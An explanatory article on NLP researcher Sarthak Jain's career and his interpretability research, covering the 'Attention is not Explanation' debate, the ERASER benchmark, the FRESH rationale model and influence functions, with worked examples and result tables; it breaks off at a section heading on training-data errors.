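# The career and research of Sarthak Jain

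## Who is Sarthak Jain, and how has his career run?

Sarthak Jain is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. His best-known paper is "Attention is not Explanation", which he wrote in 2019 with Byron Wallace, his PhD adviser at Northeastern University in Boston. Many language models of the time gave each word in a text a weight, and researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and took the words with the highest weights to be the reasons for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace disputed this interpretation. Jain later worked on other ways of explaining what models do, finished his doctorate in 2022 and then joined AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, as an applied scientist.

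### Education and jobs

Most of the dates come from the CV that Jain put online in August 2023. He studied computer engineering at Delhi Technological University from August 2013 to May 2017, and before graduating he published two papers, neither of which had much to do with explaining models. The first, written with Shashank Batra, dealt with sentiment analysis (working out whether a text is favourable) across languages, and appeared in 2015 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. The second, which he wrote alone for a student workshop in 2016, was about answering questions from a database of facts.

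Jain did his PhD from September 2017 to July 2022. He worked on medical text first, with a 2017 workshop paper on spotting Twitter posts about bad reactions to drugs and a 2018 paper on representing the abstracts of biomedical articles. The attention paper followed in 2019. In 2020 he had three papers at one meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, two on explanations and one on extracting information from scientific articles. His dissertation is titled *The Model Thinks What?! Interpreting Deep NLP Models with Rationales and Influence*.

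Jain spent three summers of his doctorate as a research intern. From June to August 2019 he was at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, extracting results from machine learning papers. He worked on biomedical literature at Microsoft Health Futures from May to August 2020. From May to August 2021 he was at Adobe, working on influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were given more or less weight.

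Jain started at AWS AI Labs in September 2022. According to his CV, he worked on the team developing Titan, a family of Amazon foundation models (large general-purpose models that people adapt to particular uses), and supervised an intern working on getting language models to satisfy constraints.

According to his biography in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The Big Picture Workshop* (2023), the proceedings of a meeting on 7 December 2023, Jain was working on generative AI models at AWS. This is the last firmly dated record of his job. He still described himself online as an applied scientist there in December 2025, but this is weaker evidence because people often leave such pages unchanged for years.

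The later paper *From Instructions to Constraints* (2024) matches the intern project in his CV. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (February 2025) has no similar link to his CV, but it is very probably his because four of its other authors (Qiang Ning, Shuai Wang, Yassine Benajiba and Dan Roth) also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

Jain should not get credit for Nova, the generation of Amazon models that came after Titan. In its technical report, Amazon (2025) names everyone who spent at least a fifth of the programme's duration on it and had a measurable effect on one of the models or services. The list has hundreds of names, including a Sarthak Khanna, but not Jain's. His absence doesn't mean that he had left the company or never worked on Nova, since the list leaves out anyone who worked on it more briefly.

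### Wallace and the other collaborators

Wallace co-wrote 13 of the 18 papers in Jain's CV. Of the other five, two date from Delhi and two match the subjects of Jain's internships. According to the speaker's biography in a CHIP seminar announcement, *BCH AI and Machine Learning Working Group Journal Club*, Wallace received a PhD from Tufts University in 2012 and taught at Brown and the University of Texas at Austin before moving to Northeastern. Wallace's research applies language processing to health. Geary reports in *How a Data Science Professor May Help Your Doctor* that doctors cannot keep up with the published trials, and that Wallace wants software that will find all of them and work out which treatments the evidence favours.

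Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter wrote "Attention is not not Explanation", the best-known rebuttal of Jain and Wallace's attention paper, and then worked with the two of them on a paper about building more trustworthy explanations. Jay DeYoung and Eric Lehman worked with Jain on ERASER, a benchmark for models that output reasons for their answers. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Sameer Singh worked with him on tracing predictions to training data.

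### Why he took up interpretability

While still a student, Jain explained his interest in interpretability in *Sarthak Jain*, a question-and-answer profile from Khoury College, Northeastern's computer science college. He most wanted to build a system that would help healthcare providers review the existing literature and get accurate answers to very specific questions from a large body of clinical text. In medicine, he said, you have to provide theoretical guarantees that your system works, and most machine learning systems are black boxes that rarely provide any. For these systems to be widely adopted, researchers would have to "open up these black boxes" and make them easier for end users to interpret.

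The argument has a gap, because making a system easier to interpret doesn't guarantee that it works. An explanation that users find easy to follow might give them confidence without that guarantee. Much of Jain's later research is about this danger, so perhaps it is unfair to hold a few lines in a student profile to a high standard.

He explained the motive more concretely in December 2023, in a joint talk with Wiegreffe at the Big Picture Workshop in Singapore. Their slides, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), trace his interest to the needs of curators, who read research papers and record the findings. In the running example, a model reads a clinical trial report and answers no when asked whether dextran improves the outcome over gelatin. A curator can't do much with a bare "no" and needs to see the passage that the answer rests on, here a phrase about whether a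 difference between groups was significant. A heat map over the text seems to supply that passage, and Jain and Wallace studied whether it really does.

### Other people of the same name

The *Sarthak Jain* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, carries a warning that it mixes the work of different people. It lists the attention paper alongside papers on group testing, speech emotion recognition and a Bluetooth device for detecting when a buffalo is calving. Entries closer to Jain's own subject are easier to misattribute. A 2023 conference paper on question answering and summarisation over biomedical documents could easily pass for his, but its other authors appear on none of his known papers, and he leaves it out of a CV dated two months after the conference season. Another bibliographic page titled *Sarthak Jain* carries a similar warning and includes a 2025 language model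 for cybersecurity.

The ACL Anthology, the field's standard archive, lists ViBe, a benchmark for hallucination in text-to-video models, with his papers on the page *Sarthak Jain*. The Sarthak Jain who worked on it is more likely an undergraduate researcher of the same name. The undergraduate began working under Amitava Das, one of ViBe's authors, in March 2024, and also works on speech emotion, which would explain several more of the stray entries.

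At least one paper that Jain doesn't list is probably his. In September 2019, a group at the Allen Institute posted a preprint on SUPP.AI, a tool for finding evidence that dietary supplements interact with drugs. A Sarthak Jain is among its authors, and Jain had finished his internship at the institute a month earlier.

The evidence that Jain wrote the explanation papers is stronger. The GitHub account "successar" holds the code for the attention paper and four later projects on explaining models, and his email address also contains "successar".

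### Attention, rationales and faithfulness

The rest of Jain's work is hard to follow without a few technical ideas, which one example is enough to explain. A model is given the film review "dull plot, superb acting" and has to decide whether the critic liked the film.

The model first turns each word into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The part that does this is the encoder. A common encoder in 2019 was the BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so that the vector for "acting" also carries something of the "superb" before it. Next the model gives each word an attention weight. The weights are never negative and they sum to one, and the model uses them to average the vectors:

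c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + α₄h₄

Here each h is the vector for one word, each α is that word's attention weight, and c is the weighted average of the vectors. A final layer uses c to make a prediction.

In a simplified example, each vector is a single number, positive if it counts towards a good review and negative if it counts against one. The encoder produces −2 for "dull", −1 for "plot", +3 for "superb" and also +3 for "acting", because it has mixed in the neighbouring "superb". With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 2.1, so the verdict is favourable. A heat map of those weights shows "superb" as the darkest word, and most people would be satisfied with that. If the last two weights are swapped, the average and the verdict stay the same, but the darkest word becomes "acting", which isn't praise on its own.

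These numbers are made up and aren't evidence about real models, but they show why someone might be suspicious. The model applies each weight to a vector that may already hold information from several words. At the start of their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe asked, among other questions, whether attention and input words really match one to one.

A rationale is a piece of the input text given as the reason for a prediction. For the film review, it might be "superb acting". People can mark rationales by hand, or a model can produce them. *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions* describes a common design in which one component picks out some of the words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone.

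An explanation can be good in two quite different ways. It is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output; *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) similarly defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the model's logic. It is plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose that nearly all the very short reviews in the training data were favourable, and the model learned to judge reviews only by their length. Then "superb acting" is a plausible but false explanation of its verdict. The faithful explanation is "The review is four words long." No reader would accept that as a reason to think the critic enjoyed the film, but you would want to know it before trusting the model with another review.

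Researchers can test an explanation's plausibility by asking people, but testing its faithfulness is much harder because nobody has an independent record of why the model produced its output.

### His views in 2023

This distinction is at the centre of what Jain has said in public about interpretability. Outside his papers, he has said little beyond the student profile, a blog post answering Wiegreffe and Pinter, and the 2023 talk. He and Wiegreffe produced the slides for the talk together, so the conclusions are shared, and he might have put them differently alone. Sebastian Ruder, one of the organisers, explains in NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* that they invited researchers whose results disagreed to sort out the disagreement together on stage, and that the speakers met several times to prepare.

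Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that faithfulness and plausibility each have their merits and that researchers must evaluate them separately. They also agreed that attention can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions in LSTMs, the recurrent networks both sides had studied, depending on the dataset and the model. That is a much milder claim than the title "Attention is not Explanation". Many people had trusted attention weights partly because they are easy to compute and satisfying to look at. Since no ground truth exists for faithfulness, Jain and Wiegreffe thought researchers who propose a test of it have to persuade readers that the test is meaningful. They also warned against loose analogies between machines and people.

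Jain and Wiegreffe were less sure that the old question still mattered in its original form. The models in the 2019 paper had one layer of attention, which produced one set of weights for each text. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have many layers, each with several attention mechanisms called heads, and each head produces a set of weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). For a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters reading 100 tokens, Jain and Wiegreffe counted 40 layers times 40 heads times 100 tokens, or 160,000 sets of weights. They concluded that attention was no longer very useful for explaining a single answer, but that it was still worth studying to find out how transformers work in general.

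## Did "Attention is not Explanation" prove its claim?

"Attention is not Explanation" proved its claim only in part. It showed that in the recurrent models common in 2019, a heat map of attention weights was a poor guide to which words drove a prediction, and later work has mostly confirmed this. But its most striking experiment shows less than it seems to, and the paper does not establish that attention fails as an explanation in every model, which is the natural reading of the title.

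### The models and the two properties

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) starts from two properties you would expect attention weights to have if they explained predictions faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of feature importance, and changing them should change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain the same output equally well.

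Their models work like the one in the film review example. The attention module computes a score s for each of the encoder's vectors, h₁ to h_T, and a function called a softmax converts the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_T))

The output layer then makes a prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors:

ŷ = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T))

Here θ is a set of learned parameters, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the task involves a question, the attention scores depend on the question too.

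Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM encoder and, for contrast, a much simpler averaging encoder that processes each word on its own. Their tasks were text classification (film reviews, news, tweets about drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries), question answering, and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

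### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two common measures of feature importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when you delete the word.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures order every pair of words in a text. τ is 1 if the measures agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on only half, as you would expect by chance. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where it differs between classes.

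| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
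| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A τ of 0.4 means that attention and gradients put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's τ is about 0.1, or 55% of pairs, which is hardly better than chance. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector.

Jain and Wallace admitted that neither measure is ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words. If two measures order those words more or less at random, τ will be low even when they agree about the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace doubted that this noise fully explained their results, because it should have affected their other comparisons too. Yet gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than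 attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, and attention agreed with them much better when the model used the averaging encoder. This is a good answer, though they accepted that attention might still agree well with the other measures about the top few words.

### Changing the weights

In the other two experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though a word had a large weight.

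A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three words would contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the score if each had all the weight. With weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the score is

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

With weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the score is also 1.7, although the heat map now highlights a different word. If the last word gets the large weight, the score falls to −0.4 and the prediction flips, so the weights matter here. But two shuffles in three leave the score at 1.7, which makes the median change zero. A small median means that a typical shuffle barely changes the score, but a few shuffles can still change it a lot.

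Jain and Wallace then searched deliberately for misleading weights. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights as different as possible from the real ones that kept the output within 0.01 of the original for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ β_t ln(β_t / m_t), where m_t = (α_t + β_t) / 2

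This is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. The two sets that give 1.7 in the example are about 0.31 apart. Jain and Wallace often found alternatives close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the real weights were highest on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the verdict. The search moved the attention to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

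The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search couldn't find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace guessed that a few words are near-conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when the weight moves off them. In terms of the example, only one word has a large positive contribution, so moving the weight to other words can't preserve the output.

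"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges several limits to its experiments. The model's own attention module might be very unlikely to produce the weights that the search found, and a text might contain several adequate reasons for the same answer. The experiments also covered only a few kinds of attention and no tasks that produce text, such as translation.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with changed weights. They had first made their case in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of their objections.

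One objection is that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the model that produced them. A trained model computes these weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and never showed that any actual model would produce the new ones. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing them, since an average IMDB review has 179 words and the search could therefore adjust 179 weights to match a single number, the model's prediction.

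Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation needn't be the only one. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", a heat map that highlights either word gives a real reason for the verdict. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the heat map that highlights "was". If a model can get its verdict from the vector at "was", the BiLSTM has presumably put information from other words there, so the map highlights the wrong word.

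They went on to run four tests of their own on LSTM classifiers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models with every word's weight fixed at the same value. If a model does just as well this way, it didn't need attention, and its attention weights are a poor source of explanations. On SST and the two news datasets, F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. On diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets as a result. One of these was 20 Newsgroups, the source of Jain and Wallace's most dramatic correlations, so those correlations deserve less emphasis than they usually get.

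Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't improve the simpler model's predictions. The table gives that model's F1 score with weights from different sources, including the adversarial model described below.

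| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better on all four datasets with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a weight can mark a useful word without showing how the LSTM used it. The adversarial weights might also work badly in the simpler model and still accurately show where the adversarial LSTM gets its information.

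**A trained adversary.** To deal with the detachment problem, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to reproduce the first model's outputs with weights as different as possible. Its training objective was to minimise

(difference in output) − λ × (difference in weights)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. This is the fairest version of Jain and Wallace's experiment, and the results are mixed. On IMDB, the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905 against the original 0.902. On diabetes, a similar divergence of 0.646 cost a lot of accuracy, with F1 down from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are often easy to manipulate, but that the search over individual texts had considerably exaggerated how easy.

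Much of the original claim survives. The weak correlations stand, and for some tasks a real model can give nearly the same answers with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this should worry anyone who wants an attention map to give the one true explanation. But a set of weights that no model produced doesn't show that the real weights explain nothing. In their plain-language account, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted the point about mixing. They thought that the answer depends on the task and that researchers should test each case.

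### Other evidence from the same period

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that was easier for attention to pass. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the output layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In their main models, which attend to whole sentences at the last step, removing the sentence with the most attention left the decision unchanged in more than 80% of documents. This may be partly because the evidence is often spread over several sentences. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, removing items in order of their gradients changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention, for over half of the test documents. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance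 and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

A follow-up by Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, addresses the worry that attention was unnecessary in some of the original tasks. They trained models on hospital notes to predict outcomes such as death within a year, readmission to intensive care and complications after hip or knee surgery. Attention clearly helped, raising the LSTM's AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by about 0.1, for example from 0.74 to 0.83 when predicting death within a year. But a simple logistic regression on word counts scored 0.82, so attention only brought the LSTM up to the level of a much older method.

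The weights still agreed only modestly with gradients, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49 for the LSTM, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for a simple encoder. Most predictions also stayed about the same when the weights changed. In a new test, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned weights with weights based on each word's coefficient in a logistic regression. For predicting death within a year, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 when they swapped the weights after training, and to 0.82 when they trained the LSTM with the new weights from the start. One fixed rule sets the weights for every patient, so a search with too much freedom can't explain this result. The evidence is still limited, because two models can have the same AUC and disagree about individual patients.

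### What a weight leaves out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approached the question mathematically. They studied a transformer classifier with one layer, for which they could write down what each kind of explanation measures. With a single attention head, the model's score is

f = α₁(W · v₁) + … + α_T(W · v_T)

where v_t is the vector that the head takes from word t, and W is the final layer. A word's contribution is therefore its weight multiplied by W · v_t, and a heat map shows only the weight. In the three-word example with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the contributions are 1.6, 0.2 and −0.1. The last two words look identical on a heat map, although one raises the score and the other lowers it.

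Lopardo and colleagues proved that LIME takes the final layer into account. LIME is a popular method that removes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, its score for a word is roughly proportional to the difference between the word's contribution and that of a blank token in the same place. Gradients also take the final layer into account, but the gradient for a word contains that word's attention weight as a factor, so some correlation between attention and gradients is built in. This is also true in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, so its high correlations are weaker evidence that its weights are faithful.

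### Transformer language models

The numbers from 2019 don't transfer to current language models. To repeat the experiments on these models, you first have to decide how to combine the attention weights from all the heads and layers, and people often average them.

The problem of mixing carries over to transformers and is probably worse there, because a BiLSTM mixes the words before a single attention step, whereas a transformer mixes them again in every layer. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that by the middle layers a word's vector no longer closely resembled its original vector. When they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible. They give no figures for these results, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but it is a reason to doubt a map that merely looks right.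 Attention rollout tries to trace the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), it assumes that the weights give the proportions in which the model mixes the words. The algebra above suggests why this is doubtful, since a vector can have a large weight and contribute nothing.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation in generative models by 16–24%, expecting this to help the models use earlier context. The change had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, seemed to harm a larger LLaMA, and had mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. This is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter, because the average weight in OPT rose only from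 0.0113 to 0.0131, the LLaMA results rest on two random seeds, and the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a wider move from looking at attention weights to switching off whole heads and measuring how much worse the model performs. This tests cause and effect directly, but if two heads do the same job, removing either one does little harm, and you might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

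The best recent evidence in favour of attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much a model's answer would change if you removed a given part of the text. The average over all heads was sometimes a bad predictor, especially for the model Phi-3.5-mini. So they gave each head its own coefficient θ and scored each part of the text by

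score = Σ θ_head × (attention from that head)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from experiments in which they removed random parts of texts. On new texts, the scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many removals for every answer. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Transformer attention therefore contains a good deal of information about which words mattered, even where a simple average hides it. But somebody has to find out which heads to trust, and for each model this took the researchers the equivalent of about 64,000 runs.

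## How did he try to make explanations trustworthy?

Jain named his two approaches in the subtitle of his 2022 dissertation, *Interpreting Deep NLP Models with Rationales and Influence*. With rationales, he tried to identify the words that led to a prediction, as attention heat maps were supposed to do, but in a way that others could check. With influence, he looked for the training examples behind a prediction. The rationale work produced a guarantee, though a narrower one than it first appears. The influence work is useful for finding mistakes in training data, but it relies on approximations that may not hold for large models.

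### Scoring rationales

In 2019, researchers were testing their rationale models on different datasets with different measures, so it was hard to tell which methods worked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets into one format. Jain was joint first author with Jay DeYoung and Nazneen Rajani. The datasets' tasks were to judge film reviews, check factual claims, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions about clinical trials, Wikipedia articles, short passages and common sense. In every dataset, people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer.

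Comparing a model's rationale with these marks tests whether it is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the text, r is the rationale, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. If the rationale matters, removing it should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. If the rationale is enough by itself, the probability should hardly fall when the model sees only the rationale, so the sufficiency score should be low, despite its name.

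Suppose a model gives "dull plot, superb acting" a 0.80 probability of being favourable, with "superb acting" as the rationale. The probability is 0.10 for "dull plot" alone and 0.95 for "superb acting" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. Sufficiency is negative because including "dull plot" lowers the probability.

Some methods score every word instead of picking out a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues treated the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and averaged the results. The table shows comprehensiveness for the five datasets with shorter texts. The last two columns show agreement with people, where a score of 1 means that a method ranks all the words people marked above all the others.

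| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random | Human agreement, attention | Human agreement, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.417 | 0.280 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.235 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC (short passages) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.606 | 0.544 |
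| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.395 | 0.513 |

On MultiRC, attention matched human explanations better than LIME did, but removing the words attention weighted most changed the model's predictions hardly more than removing random words. This is what you'd expect from an explanation that is more plausible than faithful.

LIME's lead is harder to interpret because LIME gets its own scores by deleting words, so a test based on deletion probably favours it. Deletion also produces broken text unlike anything in the training data, and a model might lose confidence for that reason alone. DeYoung and colleagues described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

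### A model that sees only the rationale

Another option is to build a model that can't use anything outside its rationale. DeYoung and colleagues considered such models faithful by construction and didn't calculate the two faithfulness scores for them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduced one such model, FRESH. Jain and Wallace wrote the paper with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had been on the other side of the attention dispute.

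The idea of separating selection from prediction was older. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained a selector and a classifier together. Ordinary gradient training can't handle a selector that either keeps a word or drops it, so they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The results depended heavily on the random starting point. When Jain and colleagues ran this model on SST from five starting points, the F1 of its better version ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

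FRESH avoids the problem by training the parts separately:

1. Train a model on the full texts in the usual way. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that was then the standard choice for classification, and its variants.
2. Use this model to score every word, by attention or by gradients.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the words with the highest scores or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
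4. Train a second model on the kept words alone, and use it to make the predictions.

The scores in step 2 don't need to be faithful, so Jain could use attention here without contradicting himself. The rationale explains the second model, which receives only the words in the rationale.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the 2016 model and with a 2019 model by Joost Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov, which avoids reinforcement learning. The table gives the average F1 for the best version of each.

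| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 model | 2019 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AG News (topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost almost nothing on film reviews and MultiRC. It lost the most on SST, where the average sentence has 17 words, so a rationale is only three or four words long.

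The human ratings are less impressive. Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers rationales from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions and asked them to work out the answer from the rationale alone. The workers got 92% of the film reviews right with unbroken passages from FRESH, compared with 88% for the 2016 model and 99% for rationales that people had marked. But they also got 84% right with randomly chosen passages, perhaps because each passage was 30% of a review, which is more than 200 words. On MultiRC, they got 69% right with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones, a small difference for only 100 questions. They found the 2016 model's film passages slightly easier to read, rating them 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for FRESH's.

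### Can the selection give away the answer?

The guarantee covers only the second model. The first model processes the whole text and selects the words passed to the second, so the selection can carry information that isn't in the words themselves.

Suppose the first model is the one from the earlier example, which classifies reviews only by their length. It happens to give its highest score to "acting" in short reviews and to "plot" in long ones. The second model receives only "acting" or "plot" and learns that "acting" means a good review. Its rationale is faithful in the sense that the model used only the word "acting". But the prediction depends on the review's length, which nobody would guess from the rationale.

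In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain and colleagues concede much of this, saying that they can't readily explain why FRESH selects a particular rationale or how the second model uses it. *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions* goes further, arguing on philosophical and empirical grounds that rationale models may be less interpretable than people expect and need more rigorous evaluation.

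When a selector and a classifier train together, the selector is rewarded for anything that helps the classifier, including a secret code. In FRESH, the first model finishes training before the second one starts, so training doesn't reward a code, although one could still arise by accident. In the human study, people did nearly as well as the second model on film reviews, so those rationales must usually have contained evidence that a person could read. Leakage is still possible on any given text, and you would have to test for it, for example by changing words outside the rationale and checking whether the prediction changes.

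So "faithful by construction" is true of the classifier but too strong for the whole system. Still, you know for certain which words the classifier didn't read, which you can't learn from a heat map.

### Influence functions

Even a perfectly faithful rationale doesn't show where the model learned to treat the highlighted words as evidence. If a model labels a tweet toxic because of an exclamation mark, you'd want to see the training examples that led it to do this, and influence functions are a way to find them. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied it to language models before Jain took it up.

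The influence of training example k on a test example is

I(test, k) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example. ∇L(k) is the gradient of the loss on training example k, or how that loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Multiplying ∇L(k) by −H⁻¹ estimates how the parameters would shift if example k counted slightly more in training. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(test) estimates the resulting change in the loss on the test example.

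With a single parameter, all of these are ordinary numbers. If ∇L(test) is −2, ∇L(k) is −1 and H is 4, the influence is −(−2)(−1)/4 = −0.5. Because the influence is negative, giving the training example more weight would lower the test loss, so the example supports the correct answer. Removing it from a training set of 1,000 is like changing its weight by −1/1,000, so the test loss should rise by about 0.0005.

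### Is the expensive method worth it?

BERT has so many parameters that storing H would take about 12 petabytes. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), joint first authors Jain and Pouya Pezeshkpour, with Wallace and colleagues, tested whether methods that need less computation would work. The simplest found the training examples whose vectors inside the model were most similar to the test example's. This took about 0.2 seconds for the 1,821 test sentences in SST, compared with an estimated six days for influence functions that covered only the top five layers of BERT.

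Pezeshkpour and colleagues then removed the 500 training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell. On SST, it fell by 0.54 with the best similarity measure, by 0.53 with influence functions for the last layer, and by 0.02 when they removed examples at random. On MNLI, an inference dataset, influence functions did better: the probability fell by 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the best similarity measure.

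They also looked for the source of a known mistake. Inference models often assume that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For test examples with this error, the training example that influence functions ranked highest had a word overlap of 0.43, barely above the 0.40 of a random example. Choosing examples by similarity gave an overlap of up to 0.56. Influence functions tend to rank the same few training examples with large losses first for every test example, and adjusting for the size of the gradients to correct this raised their overlap to 0.55. Similarity did well for a method that needs very little computation, but as Pezeshkpour and colleagues admit, similar examples may not have had any influence at all.

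### Finding errors in training data

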